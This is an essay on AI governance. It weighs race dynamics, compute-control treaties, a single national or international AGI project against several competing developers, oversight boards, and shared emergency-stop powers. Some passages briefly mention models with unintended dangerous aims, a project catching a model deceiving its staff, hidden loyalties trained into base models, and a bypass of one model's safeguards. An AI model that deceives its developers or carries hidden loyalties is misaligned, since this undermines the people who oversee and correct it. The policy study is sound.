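Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a longer plan from the AI Futures Project that would delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. In the race model, extra teams usually raise the danger, so sharing power is much safer once a limit that everyone can verify has removed the gain from cutting corners.

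### How the chance to stop could disappear

Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that if governments put off agreeing to restrain AI, perhaps until after a frightening accident, they may no longer be able to do so. Barnett starts from a possible treaty that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. Governments would gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories make them, and restrict research that would let developers do more with less computing power. Running existing, safer models would remain legal.

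This depends on large training runs being easy to find. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch far smaller groups of chips. Deleting the model would not restore trust, because nobody knows how to prove to another country that no copy survives.

The paper lists 15 ways of losing control and judges how easily governments could reverse each.

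| Reversal | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; a dangerous model's creation or release; the release of AI that can spread without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of chips; chip factories in many more countries; training spread across many small sites; society coming to depend on AI |
| Possible | Countries refusing inspections; growing political influence of AI companies; weak penalties for cheating |

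Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, then in three years it would take about 3,700 chips at the slower rate, or a single chip at the faster rate, which no inspector could hope to find. The range is so wide that governments can't know how many years they have, and Barnett sees no clear sign that would warn them before they lost the option. He therefore recommends acting early.

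His proposals, which stop short of a halt, would have governments find existing stocks of chips, require new chips to report their location, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and make developers report dangerous abilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust, which is some reason to think that rivals could accept intrusive monitoring, although AI chips, unlike missiles, have many uses.

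Some of these measures would concentrate power. Barnett suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large data centres instead. That would make chips easier to count, but it would also let a few cloud companies, and the governments with authority over them, cut off almost anyone, including an opposition party or a critical evaluator. Any such rule should come with a right to rent on equal terms and a court that can quickly reverse an unfair refusal. Tracking where chips are seems a much safer first step than deciding who may buy them.

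### Competition that rewards safety

Amodei answers the pessimism of race models by arguing that companies also compete to look responsible, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. He sees a similar effect with customers and the press. He accepts that competition can also drive standards down.

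The race model can include such a reward. Suppose each unit of safety brings a team a benefit of *r* whether or not it wins, through easier recruitment or more sales. A team then loses more from a small cut in safety, and the balance point becomes *s* = (μ/*e*)(1/*n* + *r*). In the earlier example with five hostile teams, a reward of 0.1 raises the safety level from 0.4 to 0.6 and a reward of 0.3 raises it to 1, so competition need not make developers reckless if enough people reward caution.

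Rivals can also expose faults that a single developer would miss or hide, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025. One company's openness may encourage another's. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss data within weeks of Pachocki's article and said he was responding in kind.

Amodei admits that although leading gives a company more influence over others, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one to be responsible and one to reach superintelligence. That trade-off is a bad one if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes they are.

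Amodei's evidence comes mostly from his own experience of recruitment, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Still, the mechanism is plausible for practices that outsiders can see, such as a published safety policy or an evaluator who works on site. It is weaker for precautions that customers and job applicants never see, such as thorough checks of a training run for hidden loyalties. Those precautions are also the easiest to drop when a competitor is a few weeks ahead.

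## One AI project or several

If competition pushes developers to cut precautions, governments could end it by letting only one project build frontier AI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China urged Congress to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in secret. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership for a different reason. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and doesn't trust oligarchs with it. Either plan would give whoever ran the project more power than any developer has today.

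### Racing, power and theft

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed this trade-off in a December 2024 note for Forethought, updated in March 2025. They asked whether Western countries (in practice, mostly the United States) should have one project training the most advanced models or several. Several developers under one strict regulator still count as several projects, because nobody has sole control of the technology.

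A single project would have no Western rival to race against. Hadshar and Davidson expect this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race one another and regulation could limit racing between separate companies. A single project would also lose whatever incentive competitors have to outdo one another on safety.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might extend the American lead, leaving time to pause later. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) adds that a democracy cannot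 beat China at centralisation, because an authoritarian state faces no consequences at home for concentrating power.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would leave no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose abuses. The merged project could keep its best model for itself, whereas competing companies have to sell theirs to stay in business. A president could also work far more closely with one developer than with five. The law could require the project to sell access through many companies and forbid it to lobby or invest in the media, but these rules would last only as long as the policy did.

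A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft of model weights, and more money and government help to defend them. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. Hadshar and Davidson think China might be no less likely to steal weights from a single project than from several.

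On balance they lean against a merger because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure. They accept that they could be wrong if several companies prove impossible to secure, if regulation fails to restrain the race, or if China cannot keep up with a merged American project. Their judgement also depends on how they rank the dangers, and they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many estimates. Someone who put it at 50% could accept their whole argument about power and still want a single project.

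### The case for a single project

Each project that builds a very capable system might produce one with dangerous aims its developers never intended. If each project has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is 23%. This danger exists even if nobody is racing. Supporters of a single project add that attack may be much easier than defence. A pandemic is easier to start than to stop, so having a safe system a few months before somebody else builds a dangerous one might not protect anyone.

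The reply is that each extra project is also another chance to discover how to make AI safe. Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of succeeding.

| What the world needs | Chance with one project | Chance with five projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one project makes its AI safe | 40% | 92% |
| Every project makes its AI safe | 40% | 1% |

Five projects are much better than one if one success is enough, because the successful developer can share its method or use its AI to defend everyone else, but much worse if a single failure is fatal. One success may be enough while AI systems are too weak to cause a global disaster on their own, and stop being enough once they can design weapons that nobody can defend against. Developers also use similar methods, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, which would shrink the difference in both cases. A company might also refuse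 to share a valuable method with its competitors.

A single project can also stop development without losing ground to a Western rival, for example to investigate after its staff catch a model deceiving them. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, other developers carried on. Had OpenAI been the only Western developer, its decision would have stopped the whole Western frontier. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project would not need that exception for Western rivals. It might still want one for China, and no competitor would be watching if the project used that exception.

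Secrets are easier to guard in one project than in several companies because thieves can target the weakest company. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into a central project. If they instead had to split their efforts among three companies, with a one-in-three chance at each, they would steal at least one model about 70% of the time. Three companies would be as secure as the central project only if the chance at each were about 21%. A theft from the weakest company would matter less if its model were well behind the leader's, but a company that far behind would do little to balance the leader's power.

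### MAGIC, an exclusive global project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the clearest early proposal for a single project. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries outside the agreement. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, would remain legal.

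MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and redesign them until they could prove the models were safe. They would wait until then to build more capable models, and would build them slowly. If they found no proof, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in an isolated facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, and promise not to join similar projects after leaving. All member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries.

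Hausenloy and his co-authors admit several weaknesses besides the need to keep lowering the threshold. A single site might slow safety research, which gains from a variety of approaches, so they also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Recruiting from every member state would make secrets harder to keep. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. It is a poor example, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. They do not address whether governments would agree to the plan.

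The paper covers keeping other developers out in much more detail than restraining the people inside. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) shows why internal restraints matter. If AI improved fast enough after the first AGI, the project that built it could become the world's government in practice, because its board would decide whom the AI obeys. Member states could cut off MAGIC's chips and electricity while it still needed them, but they might not recognise the danger until too late. A successful ban on other projects would also have removed any rival able to resist.

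### A training body that may not sell its models

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a way to limit the power of a single project. A central body would do only pretraining and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. There would then be no race within the West to train bigger models, but companies would still compete for customers.

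The central body would still have each new model before anyone else. It would probably also need AI agents to help with its own research, so it could hardly promise never to use its models. If it trained a hidden loyalty into a base model, that loyalty could reach every company's product, a common-cause failure. The body could also delay access for a company that criticised it, and so ruin that company.

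A law might forbid all this, but it would be what Madison called a parchment barrier unless somebody could enforce it against a very powerful body. The limits would be harder to ignore if a separate agency owned the data centres, ran the machines and kept a record of every job. The companies would need a legal right to receive each model at the same time and on the same terms. They would quickly complain about lost sales but have much less reason to complain about dangerous research inside the central body, so the agency would have to watch for that.

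Forethought's note also suggests almost the opposite arrangement, in which several developers keep their own models but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a milder version in July 2026, with a standards body that would test models before release. Developers might eventually have to pass its tests to sell in the United States. He modelled the body on the organisation that American stockbrokers fund to regulate themselves.

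Stanger objects that companies would be creating their own overseer. She compares the plan to Facebook's Oversight Board, which received more than $200 million but had no say when Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025. An approval body with no model of its own is safer than a central developer because it could not use one to seize power. But it would need money and members that the industry did not choose.

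### Separate functions inside one project

Hastings-Woodhouse designed safeguards for an AI project controlled by the US government, without judging whether such a project would be a good idea. Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts with binding authority. Staff would have to present evidence of safety to the board before pretraining, after pretraining, before using a model inside the project, and before giving it wider access to data or other systems. Going ahead at any of these checkpoints would require more than a simple majority of the board. One team would estimate the risks, and another would audit how the project managed them.

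Suppose four of the board's five members must approve each step, and each member is independently wrong 10% of the time. The board would approve a dangerous step only about once in 2,200 cases. It would block a safe step 8% of the time, and a safe model would get through all four checkpoints only 71% of the time. A project without close rivals could accept that much caution, but one that believed China was a few weeks behind might not accept it for long.

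Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order an immediate halt. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur on the staff might abuse the power to halt runs, but notes that requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour would limit the damage.

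The report sets aside the general problem of concentrated power, but it recommends planning for an attempted coup by people inside the project, which might call for an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The president would nominate the board, the Senate would confirm it, and no party could hold more than three of the five seats. These rules would protect against careless appointments, but not against a president who commanded both the project and the army and ignored the board. The president might even be able to start the project without Congress, before the law meant to restrain it exists. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let a president shut out other developers by reserving the computing power they need, although the Act's reach is disputed.

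The emergency stop also has a weak point, because both staff and the president would have to act through one designated person at the project. A faction that controlled that person could keep a model running. Keeping two people on duty in different places, each able to halt the run, would be an inexpensive improvement.

### Several governments in control of one project

William MacAskill has a more physical answer to a centre that ignores its limits. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes an AGI project run by the United States and eight other founders: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He models it on Intelsat, an international organisation that countries founded to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025)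 argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because AGI's main uses will probably be commercial.

The United States would have 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the aims it must follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would have 15% of the votes between them, so all nine together would have 67%, just over the two thirds required. No major decision could pass without American support, and any four founders could block one.

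Small details could undo this balance. Companies could buy some of the remaining shares but would get no votes. If companies bought all 23% of the shares open to newcomers, and those votes lapsed, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two thirds by itself. The founders' separate right to refuse would then be the only check, and MacAskill's draft treaty omits that right.

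The founders would also have physical means of resisting an American takeover. Each would hold one part of the key to the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. This protects a stored copy better than a running one, because chips have to decrypt the weights to use them and half the data centres would be in the United States. MacAskill therefore wants every founder to have a switch that can shut down the data centres. In the notes to Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he concedes that the United States might refuse, and suggests a weaker version in which each country owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

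MacAskill tentatively thinks this kind of project is the best feasible option, but he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan. He now expects a smaller jump in ability when AI begins to improve its own software, and he thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly.

### Centralising some powers and dividing others

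All of these plans centralise training but treat the other powers very differently. The table gives the main way each power can go wrong under three rules.

| Power | One holder decides | Several must agree | Any holder may act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a more capable model | It can build in a hidden loyalty | Outsiders may overtake while members argue | The least careful developer sets the risk for all |
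| Copying the weights | It can deny everyone else the model | Nobody can restore a lost model quickly | Each copy is another target for thieves |
| Releasing a model | It can keep the best model for itself | Useful models may wait for years | The most optimistic holder decides for everyone |
| Using a model in government | It can turn the model on its opponents | The response to an attack may come too late | A faction needs only one agency |
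| Auditing | One captured auditor can hide a fault | One auditor can block an inspection | Auditors repeat work, and more people learn secrets |
| Ordering a stop | It can refuse to stop its own model | One ally can keep a dangerous model running | Needless stops and threats of stops multiply |

No single arrangement is best for every power. Auditing is the easiest to divide, because duplicated work does little harm compared with a missed fault. Several auditors should each be able to inspect a model and report on it without the others' permission. The weights are the best candidate for centralising, since every extra copy adds risk. Several companies could own different models and keep them all in one or two heavily guarded facilities.

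Whoever ran those facilities would physically possess every leading model, and physical possession weakened civilian control of nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Copying the weights out should therefore require consent from both the owner and an outside body. Training a much more capable model could require agreement from the developer and a licensing body, and so could releasing it. A developer might also keep its best model to itself. One remedy Forethought proposes is to require the leading developer to sell cheap access to models close to its best.

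Government use needs a different rule, because a legislature has no time to vote during a cyberattack. It could approve kinds of use in advance, leave each decision within them to the executive, and require its consent for any new kind.

This arrangement could work with one developer or with five. Hadshar and Davidson similarly conclude that the difference between good and bad versions of either plan matters more than the number of projects. But a bad version with five developers would probably leave more people able to correct it.

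### When the power to stop becomes a threat

The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use in June 2026 shows how quickly a single holder of power can act. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software weaknesses, all of which were already known and could be found by other public models. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that both models were offline within seven hours. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions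 on 30 June after a review.

That speed would have been valuable if the danger had been real. But Anthropic was suing the same administration over its military contract at the time. Nothing in these accounts shows that the order was a punishment. Still, any developer in a dispute with the government now knows that officials can switch off its best product for 18 days without first explaining why, and an official might be able to win a concession just by mentioning that possibility.

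Giving the switch to more people would not remove this leverage. If each of MacAskill's nine founders had a 5% chance per year of shutting the data centres down without good reason, the project would have at least one needless shutdown in 37% of years. A founder could also threaten a shutdown to win a trade dispute. The version in which each country can destroy only its own chips weakens both such threats and the protection, because the American half of the chips would keep running.

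A faction could do the most harm by shutting down some copies of a model and not others. Suppose a president orders every company to shut down its most capable model, citing a real fault, while the army keeps its own copy running. Courts, journalists and the opposition would lose their best tools on the same day, and the president would have exclusive access to such a model without having stolen or built anything. A stop order should therefore also apply to the government's copies. If the armed forces needed an exception, a court or a legislative committee should have to approve it.

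The official who orders a stop should not be the one who buys from the developer or negotiates with it. A judge could review the evidence within a few days, in secret if necessary, and the order could lapse unless the judge found a specific danger. The stop would still begin at once, so these rules would do little to hinder an honest official, but an official using the stop as a bargaining threat would have to defend it to a judge with no stake in the deal.
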